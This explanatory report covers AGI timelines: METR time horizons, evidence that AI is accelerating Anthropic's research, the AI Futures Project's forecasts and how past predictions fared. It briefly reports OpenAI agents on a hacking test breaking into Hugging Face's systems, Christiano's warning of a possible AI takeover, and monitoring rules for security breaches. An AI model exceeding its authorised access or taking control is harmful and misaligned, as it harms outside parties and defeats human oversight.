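An AI agent's success depends on the kind of work as well as its length, and a single time horizon averages over these differences. OpenAI found that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 43% of those that involved building research infrastructure.

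METR's original tasks were also tidier than most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists several differences that METR acknowledges:

- Software can score every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work and judgment.
- The agent never has to cooperate or compete with anyone.
- Few tasks require it to make efficient use of a limited resource.
- Few tasks punish mistakes heavily.

METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. But OpenAI's agents also became much better at real tasks during 2026, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many office workers. The benchmark seems to be a fair guide to the direction of progress in software and AI research, but to predict poorly how much work a company can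 hand over to agents.

Progress outside software is less clear. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check.

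Many jobs also require more than 80% reliability. Extrapolating the logistic curve with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours gives a 99% horizon of only about four minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. But it expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend.

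There is no agreed horizon at which an AI becomes AGI. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's original study was of little use for predicting when AGI would arrive, though it was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. A forecaster who requires a horizon of a working year instead of a month must add 3.6 doublings, which take 10 to 25 months at the three rates. An AI that could complete year-long software projects might still be unable to run a legal case.

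A much shorter horizon might be enough for some jobs. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, however long the whole set takes. An AI that knew a firm as well as its employees do, and could reliably do a day's work in any office job, could replace much of their labour without ever completing a month-long task.

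## How AI that does AI research changes the date

Extrapolating past progress leaves out the effect of AI taking over part of the work of improving AI. If better models speed up research, their successors arrive sooner and speed it up further, so AGI could come well before the extrapolated date. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI. Within days, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts of automated AI research to 2027.

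### The feedback loop

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the loop into three steps. A model with a higher score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can do more research labour. More labour increases total research effort, which also depends on the computing power available for experiments. More effort produces a model with an even higher score.

AI can speed up research without setting off an intelligence explosion, because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Progress accelerates only if each gain speeds up research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next. Suppose the next ten points on the index take a year, and each ten-point gain makes research 1.5 times as fast but the following ten points 1.2 times as hard. Each step then takes 1.2/1.5, or 80%, as long as the one before, and ten steps take about four and a half years instead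 of ten. If research instead gets 1.2 times as fast and the problems 1.5 times as hard, each step takes 25% longer than the last, and ten steps take 33 years.

### From faster coding to faster progress

Reports of AI speeding up research often mix up how much faster people write code, how much more research work they get done, and how much faster the models improve.

Coding has sped up the most. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed about eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity and not quality. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, such as planning and analysis, researchers who spent half their time on that work could only double their output of code, even if coding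 became instant. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that the amount of other work per piece of code isn't fixed, that AI also does some of that work, or that much of the extra code is worth less.

Labour uplift covers everything researchers do, including meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold uplift as one where Anthropic would be equally happy to swap all its AI assistance for technical staff who could do four hours' work in every hour. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful. Faster coding alone has a limited effect. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes four times as fast, the same work takes 62.5% as long, an uplift of 1.6.

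Overall progress depends on labour even less directly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, stress that speeding up all progress 1.7-fold is a much bigger deal than making employees 1.7 times as productive. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose, as in the earlier example of effective compute, that physical compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute then contributes 59% of progress and better methods 41%. Suppose also that research speed rises only with the square root of labour, L, because researchers have no more chips for experiments than before. Then:

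overall pace = 0.59 + 0.41 × √L

| Labour uplift | Research speed | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | 1.3x | 1.1x |
| 4x | 2.0x | 1.4x |
| 7.4x | 2.7x | 1.7x |
| 12x | 3.5x | 2.0x |

Under these assumptions, a 1.7-fold labour uplift speeds up overall progress by only 12%. Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast would take more than seven times as much labour. The square root is a guess, and a different exponent would change these figures, but labour uplift would still exceed overall acceleration as long as computing power contributed to progress.

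### A forecast from coding uplift

The AI Futures Project used to derive its date for an automated coder (AC), worth more to its company than the human engineers, from METR's time horizons. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would do. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, now prefer to use coding uplift, for which they find the finishing line easier to estimate. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that the part AI adds, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially:

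months until AC = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which the automated coder arrives, and d is the time in months for uplift minus 1 to double. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the same growth would take about 15 months.

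The doubling time comes mostly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Part of that jump came from Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually strong for its date, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months because colleagues he respects thought growth was slower.

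Today's uplift is just as uncertain. A METR study measured only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The average answer in Anthropic's survey of April 2026 was 4. These starting points give very different dates for an automated coder:

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
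|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2x | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4x | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The finishing line matters less. The project's full model puts it at 32, which would delay the May 2028 date by under four months.

Other workers expect slower growth. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. By these figures, the value AI added rose from 30% to 100% of the value of their work without it in the first year, but would reach only 150% in the second. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them.

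The project also derived dates from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue, and found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar results. The same people chose the inputs for each method, however, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent teams. Their overall forecasts still differed a great deal:

| August 2026 forecast of an automated coder | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
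|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All these dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR had much better data than these surveys. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The team interviewed about 15 staff and saw data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

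METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's conclusion from this and other evidence that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

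That range matters for forecasts. If AGI were eight years away at the old pace, it would be about six years away at 1.3 times that pace, four at 2 times and less than three at 3 times, even if progress accelerated no further.

Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the documentation for its model Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

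METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but is substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that it will soon contribute more on its own. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight because respondents had put little effort into them and because individual productivity differs from the company's overall productivity. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. The 12-fold figure is consistent with a doubled overall pace in the rough calculation above, but both are too uncertain for either to confirm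 the other.

Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking much of this. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make its work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a road map. METR's independence makes the estimate more credible than Anthropic's own claims, but the 80% share is still a judgment that readers have to take on trust.

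Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August Anthropic said publicly that the acceleration had not reached a factor of 2. The private version of its report gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

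Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold. METR's central figures make that a close call, because AI's contribution to a doubled pace would, on its own, multiply the pace by slightly less than 2. She points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

### The forecasts of November 2026

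On 10 November, the AI Futures Project responded to METR's findings by forecasting much earlier dates. The forecasters all now expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), better than the best human teams, to arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which would at least match top experts at nearly all cognitive work, will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. That assumption may not hold, since Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry in September to slow down.

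In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. Press reports that give 2034 as the project's date repeat an older revision that these forecasts replaced.

Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's report that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. This matches METR's figures, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. They then forecast the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

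| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the ECI | July or December 2027 |
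| Use a simple model by Davidson that assumes AI can improve itself explosively through software alone | 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the project's full model that match the 1.7-fold pace | February 2027 |

The two dates for research taste depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. For uplift per point, the date is December assuming that the staff's reports are accurate, and July assuming that AI had barely sped up research a year earlier.

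Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the project's full model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4% chance of a pace of at least 1.7 in November 2026. The February 2027 result therefore comes from a small, unusual fraction of the model's simulated futures. If the model's structure is wrong, selecting the runs that match the latest figure won't fix it. Adding a second condition, that AI had sped up progress only 1.2-fold in May, gives later dates. The team looked for the source of its error but reached no firm conclusion, and it warns that it published quickly and may have made mistakes.

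The simpler extrapolations don't depend on the full model, but several of them use data from the same company, so their agreement on 2027 and 2028 is weaker evidence than it looks. The result would also be much less surprising at the low end of METR's range. If Anthropic's pace were only 1.3 times the old one and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI would be speeding up progress about 1.24-fold, within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected this year.

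The new estimate puts AI's contribution to progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario the project published in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company automates coding and then AI research during 2027. In August the project had judged that real-world progress was only 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction, but not always as far. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and found that Claude could be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If there is no slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only one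 possibility.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed the pace of AI progress on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. In Zvi's summary, Christiano predicts very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and calls for a pause until alignment and security are much better. A system able to take control from people would presumably meet many definitions of AGI, so his warning implies a serious chance of AGI in 2027, though it is not a median forecast.

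### Other causes and limits

Spending could explain faster progress without any feedback loop, because a company with fast-growing revenue can buy more chips, run more experiments and hire more researchers. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted. This is a good reply to the claim that spending alone explains the acceleration, but money still matters to the loop. AI agents need chips to run on, and a company that could not afford more of them would get less research labour from the same model.

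Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the leaders by adopting methods they have already found, but it should slow down once it catches up. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Before METR's investigation, Todd had suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue growth might slow now that it had caught up with OpenAI. He also thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

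Catch-up explains the autumn less well, when Anthropic had one of the strongest models in the world and its unreleased models continued the faster trend. The figure of 1.4 is still a good reason not to apply Anthropic's pace to the whole industry. But the date of the first AGI depends on the leading company, so one laboratory with a strong feedback loop could be enough to bring it forward.

METR notes two weaknesses in this measurement. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Naam's analysis of OpenAI's internal data supports the first concern, since it found that reliability on real research tasks grew more slowly than benchmarks predict. But the acceleration could grow as AI automates more kinds of research.

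A shortage of computing power for experiments could stop the loop even if AI labour becomes almost free. Suppose that experiments take up 30% of a research project's time and that extra labour cannot shorten them. Doing everything else ten times as fast would make the project 2.7 times as fast, and unlimited labour would make it only 3.3 times as fast. With the earlier split between compute and better methods, overall progress could never exceed about 1.9 times its old pace. Anthropic could therefore have doubled or nearly doubled its speed and be close to the limit.

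Davidson has seen economists endorse the strongest claims about such bottlenecks. He thinks the twofold pace rules those claims out, but that bottlenecks could still take hold a little later. Progress could also slow if developers cannot keep enlarging their models, because some improvements in method may appear only at larger scales of training. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but its understanding changed several times during the investigation, and it is not confident in the conclusion. Better research taste could loosen the limit, because a model that chooses experiments well learns more from the same number of chips.

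Davidson now expects full automation of AI research much sooner than he did, but thinks it only moderately more likely than before that an intelligence explosion will follow. The project's extrapolation of research taste puts the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, even if progress continues at its present pace. TED-AI, which excels at law, medicine and every other kind of cognitive work, would arrive before 2028 only if that researcher could produce it within months.

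## How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet measure how well forecasters predict AGI. People disagree about whether it already exists, so no forecast of its arrival is generally accepted as having come true, and only those whose dates have passed have clearly failed. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Researchers can instead score forecasts of nearer, clearer outcomes, such as a benchmark result or a company's revenue at the end of a year. Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated progress on these outcomes, though several well-known predictions by technology leaders set dates too early.

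### Benchmark scores

AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, ran a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's results at the end of 2025. OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open, so some of the starting scores changed partway through. Epoch AI reviewed the results:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human experts' score) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
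| SWE-Bench Verified (problems in real software) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters did well overall, though partly by luck. On FrontierMath, forecasts made before o3 had a median about 30% below the eventual result, and those made after it had a median about 10% above. The combined forecast was nearly perfect because these errors offset each other.

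For each question, between 111 and 149 people also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. If they were well calibrated, 80% of those ranges would contain it. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained the result.

These forecasters were unusual, as most came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which beats people at every task, by 2030. Less enthusiastic groups have done worse. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts on 172 questions in 2022, 38 of which now have known answers. Four of those 38 concerned AI benchmarks or contests. On average, experts had given the progress that occurred a 24.6% chance, and superforecasters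 had given it 9.7%. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely.

The same people were too optimistic about cheap hydrogen from renewable electricity and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they don't underestimate every technology. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, but individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

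In spring 2026, LEAP's panellists also expected slower progress than the recent trend implied. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them for the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. The experts' forecast implied a doubling time of about seven months, which matched METR's older, slower trend.

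Todd (2026) reports a similar mistake in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much underlying progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score that has just doubled may be about to climb steeply.

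Forecasts were furthest off on mathematical research. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. AI has since contributed to proposed solutions of two such problems, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, so 2054 now looks far too late even if neither solution earns the official prize.

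### Revenue and effects on society

Forecasters also underestimated how much customers would pay for AI. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of forecasters gave an 80% range that included it. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, so even with a correct starting figure they would have forecast $19 billion at most.

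Forecasts for 2026 were also too low. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, and that the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

AI's wider effects on society and the economy have been closer to forecasts or have lagged behind them. AI Digest's forecasters predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. By his figures, AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, compared with a typical forecast of 4%. Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score, because customers can stop paying. But companies can spend heavily on AI for years before their output changes measurably, so fast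 revenue growth is consistent with slow economic change.

### The pace of AI 2027

*AI 2027* can be scored as a whole because it describes the world in detail, a few months at a time. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with events. They calculated a pace for each measure, where 100% means progress matched the scenario and 50% means it was half as fast. The average was about 65% in February 2026. A preliminary analysis in July raised it to about 75%, and Todd cites a later range of 70% to 90%.

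The scenario was wrong in both directions:

- **Software benchmark.** It had AI rising from 72% to 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025. By Lifland and Kokotajlo's count, the best score was 74.5%.
- **Company value.** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, about four months after the scenario's leading companies reached that value.
- **Revenue.** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026, according to Todd, Anthropic's was about $65 billion, while the scenario had $38 billion for the largest company.
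- **Size of the lead.** The scenario put the leader three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The AI Futures Project estimates that the real lead among American companies was two months at most.

AI's contribution to research scored only 17%. In a reply on Second Thoughts, the project attributed this mostly to lowering its estimate of how much AI was helping research in early 2025. Its original estimate was too high because it published the scenario before METR released a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools.

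*AI 2027* places the path from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, that path would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. The project's forecasts of November 2026 are earlier than this calculation suggests because they account for AI speeding up AI research. Todd adds that *AI 2027* described the course its writers thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast.

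Naam is much more critical. Using OpenAI's and Google's data on real research tasks, he finds that the scenario overstates the length of task AI can complete by more than a hundredfold, far more than METR's way of timing tasks could explain. The scenario has therefore been a fairly good guide to benchmarks and revenue but a poor guide to how much real work AI can do unaided.

Kokotajlo had also forecast the years to 2026 in a 2021 blog post, which helped establish his reputation. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right, but lists a few errors. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not come. Scott Alexander, who wrote that post, worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, but *Evaluating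 “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* also calls the predictions very impressive, though its ratings are based on intuition.

### Predictions that came too early

In the best-known failure, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said about ten years ago that it was obvious AI would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. Marcus points out in *Promises are cheap* that the number of radiologists has kept growing. That disproves Hinton's advice more clearly than his prediction, because a program could read scans better than radiologists without replacing them.

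Elon Musk promised in 2019 that a million robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. In August 2026 he predicted that it would be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027 (Marcus, 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*). Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against both AI predictions and got no reply.

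AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts the forecasts by Hinton and Musk as failures, along with Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code. Of its five settled forecasts, only the one that an AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad came true. The site is anonymous and covers the "loudest" predictions, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often AI forecasts succeed.

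Some verdicts on these forecasts depend on how vague wording is read. Anthropic's coding agent was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025, so in a reasonable sense agents had joined the workforce. In March 2025, Amodei forecast how much code AI would be writing within six months. Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised That Fully Autonomous Employees Would Be* (2026) calls that forecast an utter failure, but the result depends on whose code counts, because AI could write a far larger share of the code at an AI company than among programmers in general. Futurism's other example is clearer. Anthropic's security chief said in 2025 that AI employees with their own company accounts would be working inside large firms within a year.

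Todd finds that company leaders have been only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months. He suggests reading "in six months" as "in six to 18 months". That adjustment may work for forecasts of what models can do, but it would not have corrected the robotaxi forecasts, because the arrival of robotaxis also depended on regulators, manufacturing and public trust.

Older forecasts of general AI missed by decades. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous catalogue, includes Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. In a 2012 study, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. They found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, and that experts'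 predictions were much like those of non-experts.

This record is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it can't show that forecasters are usually too early, because a list of dates that passed without AGI can only contain forecasts that were too early. A 1970 forecast that AGI would take eight years was wrong by 1978, but a forecast made today that it will take fifty years can't be shown to be too early until 2076.

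### Who chooses the questions and marks the answers

Many of the people who score these forecasts have their own reputations at stake. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, chose the scoring method for the AI Digest survey and decided how its questions resolved. About half of the questions were benchmarks related to automating AI research, which is central to his scenario. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of his colleagues finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, and that he kept his own place anonymous. A scorer has little opportunity to favour anyone when benchmark scores are public, but a survey about robots or office productivity might have produced different winners.

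The result for *AI 2027* also depends on how its predictions are scored. Seven of the 15 measured predictions concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first to keep it from dominating. They reported the resulting figure, about 65%, rather than the higher ones from treating all 15 equally, a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a review by someone else, was more generous. It listed Claude Opus 4.1 at 80% on SWE-Bench Verified, where Lifland and Kokotajlo listed 74.5%, and called the scenario's prediction remarkably close.

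Todd was answering critics who had accused his 2025 article of repeating company hype, so he has an interest in concluding that most people underestimated AI. But he also reports his own misses, including his 7% forecast for a famous mathematical problem. Marcus, who collects optimists' failures, has the opposite interest. According to Todd, Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy" a forecast by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, one of the few that anticipated AI's progress in mathematics.

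An assessment of a forecast can also go out of date quickly. In June 2026, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* judged AI revenue to be well behind Leopold Aschenbrenner's sketch of about $100 billion a year, using spring figures of roughly $25 billion for OpenAI and $20 billion for Anthropic. Todd's total for July is more than twice the sum of those two figures.

### What the errors imply for AGI

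In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but were no more accurate. Their average accuracy score was −0.014, compared with 0.059 for the later group, on a scale where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2 and higher was better. A difference that small could easily be chance (p = 0.39). This is a reason to doubt that AI is on course for HLMI in 2030 just because the forecasters expected it by then and were about right on benchmarks. The AI Futures Project also calls that inference naive.

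People who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Lifland expects it fairly soon, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that it is several decades away. Epoch AI says a crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

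The survey comparison has two limits. First, 90% of the forecasters expected HLMI by 2040, so about four-fifths of the later group expected it in the 2030s, and few can have shared the LEAP experts' view that AGI is more likely to come around 2050. Second, the comparison covers only 2025, when the median forecast was close on most benchmarks. If progress in 2026 turns out to have been much faster than expected, forecasters who gave early dates may score better.

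The effect of faster benchmark progress on an AGI forecast should depend on the reasoning behind the forecast. Suppose two forecasters think the Epoch Capabilities Index must rise by 70 points before AGI arrives. Both expected 7 points a year, but progress turns out to be 14. The first expects AGI as soon as the index has risen that far, so her estimate falls from ten years to five. The second thinks AI will then need another 20 years to master work that benchmarks don't cover. Her estimate falls from 30 years to 25, so she can still reasonably expect AGI in the 2050s.

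LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2030 for AI reaching an 80% time horizon of eight hours, meaning it succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take people eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028. METR's May estimate is less than one and a half doublings short of eight hours. The horizon would reach that length by late October 2026 if it doubles every four months, or by February 2027 if it doubles every seven. Unless progress slows sharply, the experts' date will be about three years too late. That gives them more reason than most forecasters to bring forward any AGI date that relied on this forecast, though not necessarily by three years.

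The 2022 tournament will also provide an early, imperfect test of forecasts about AGI itself. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

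## From a laboratory's model to a public service

A company that builds the first AGI could use it for months before anyone else can buy it. In 2026, Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for 15 weeks before the company put a model of similar ability on general sale. An AGI might take more or less time to reach customers, or its developer might never sell it.

### The steps from training to full access

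Developers save versions of a model throughout training, so their staff can start using an early version before the model is finished. Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, according to the system card, the safety report published with the model. Anthropic first spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment, a step it had never taken before, because a badly behaved model could damage its own systems. A failed review could have delayed internal use.

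Internal use can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release played a major part, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Standart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new rule for such cases. If monitoring software flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should stop the activity.

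Next, the developer and outside testers check the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons. Companies set thresholds for these abilities in advance. Under OpenAI's policy, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. OpenAI may still sell a Critical model if its safeguards are strong enough.

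These thresholds do not reliably predict what companies release. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" and put it on sale. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the company's first public model rated "High" for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Anthropic, by contrast, withheld Claude Mythos Preview even though its safety policy did not require it to.

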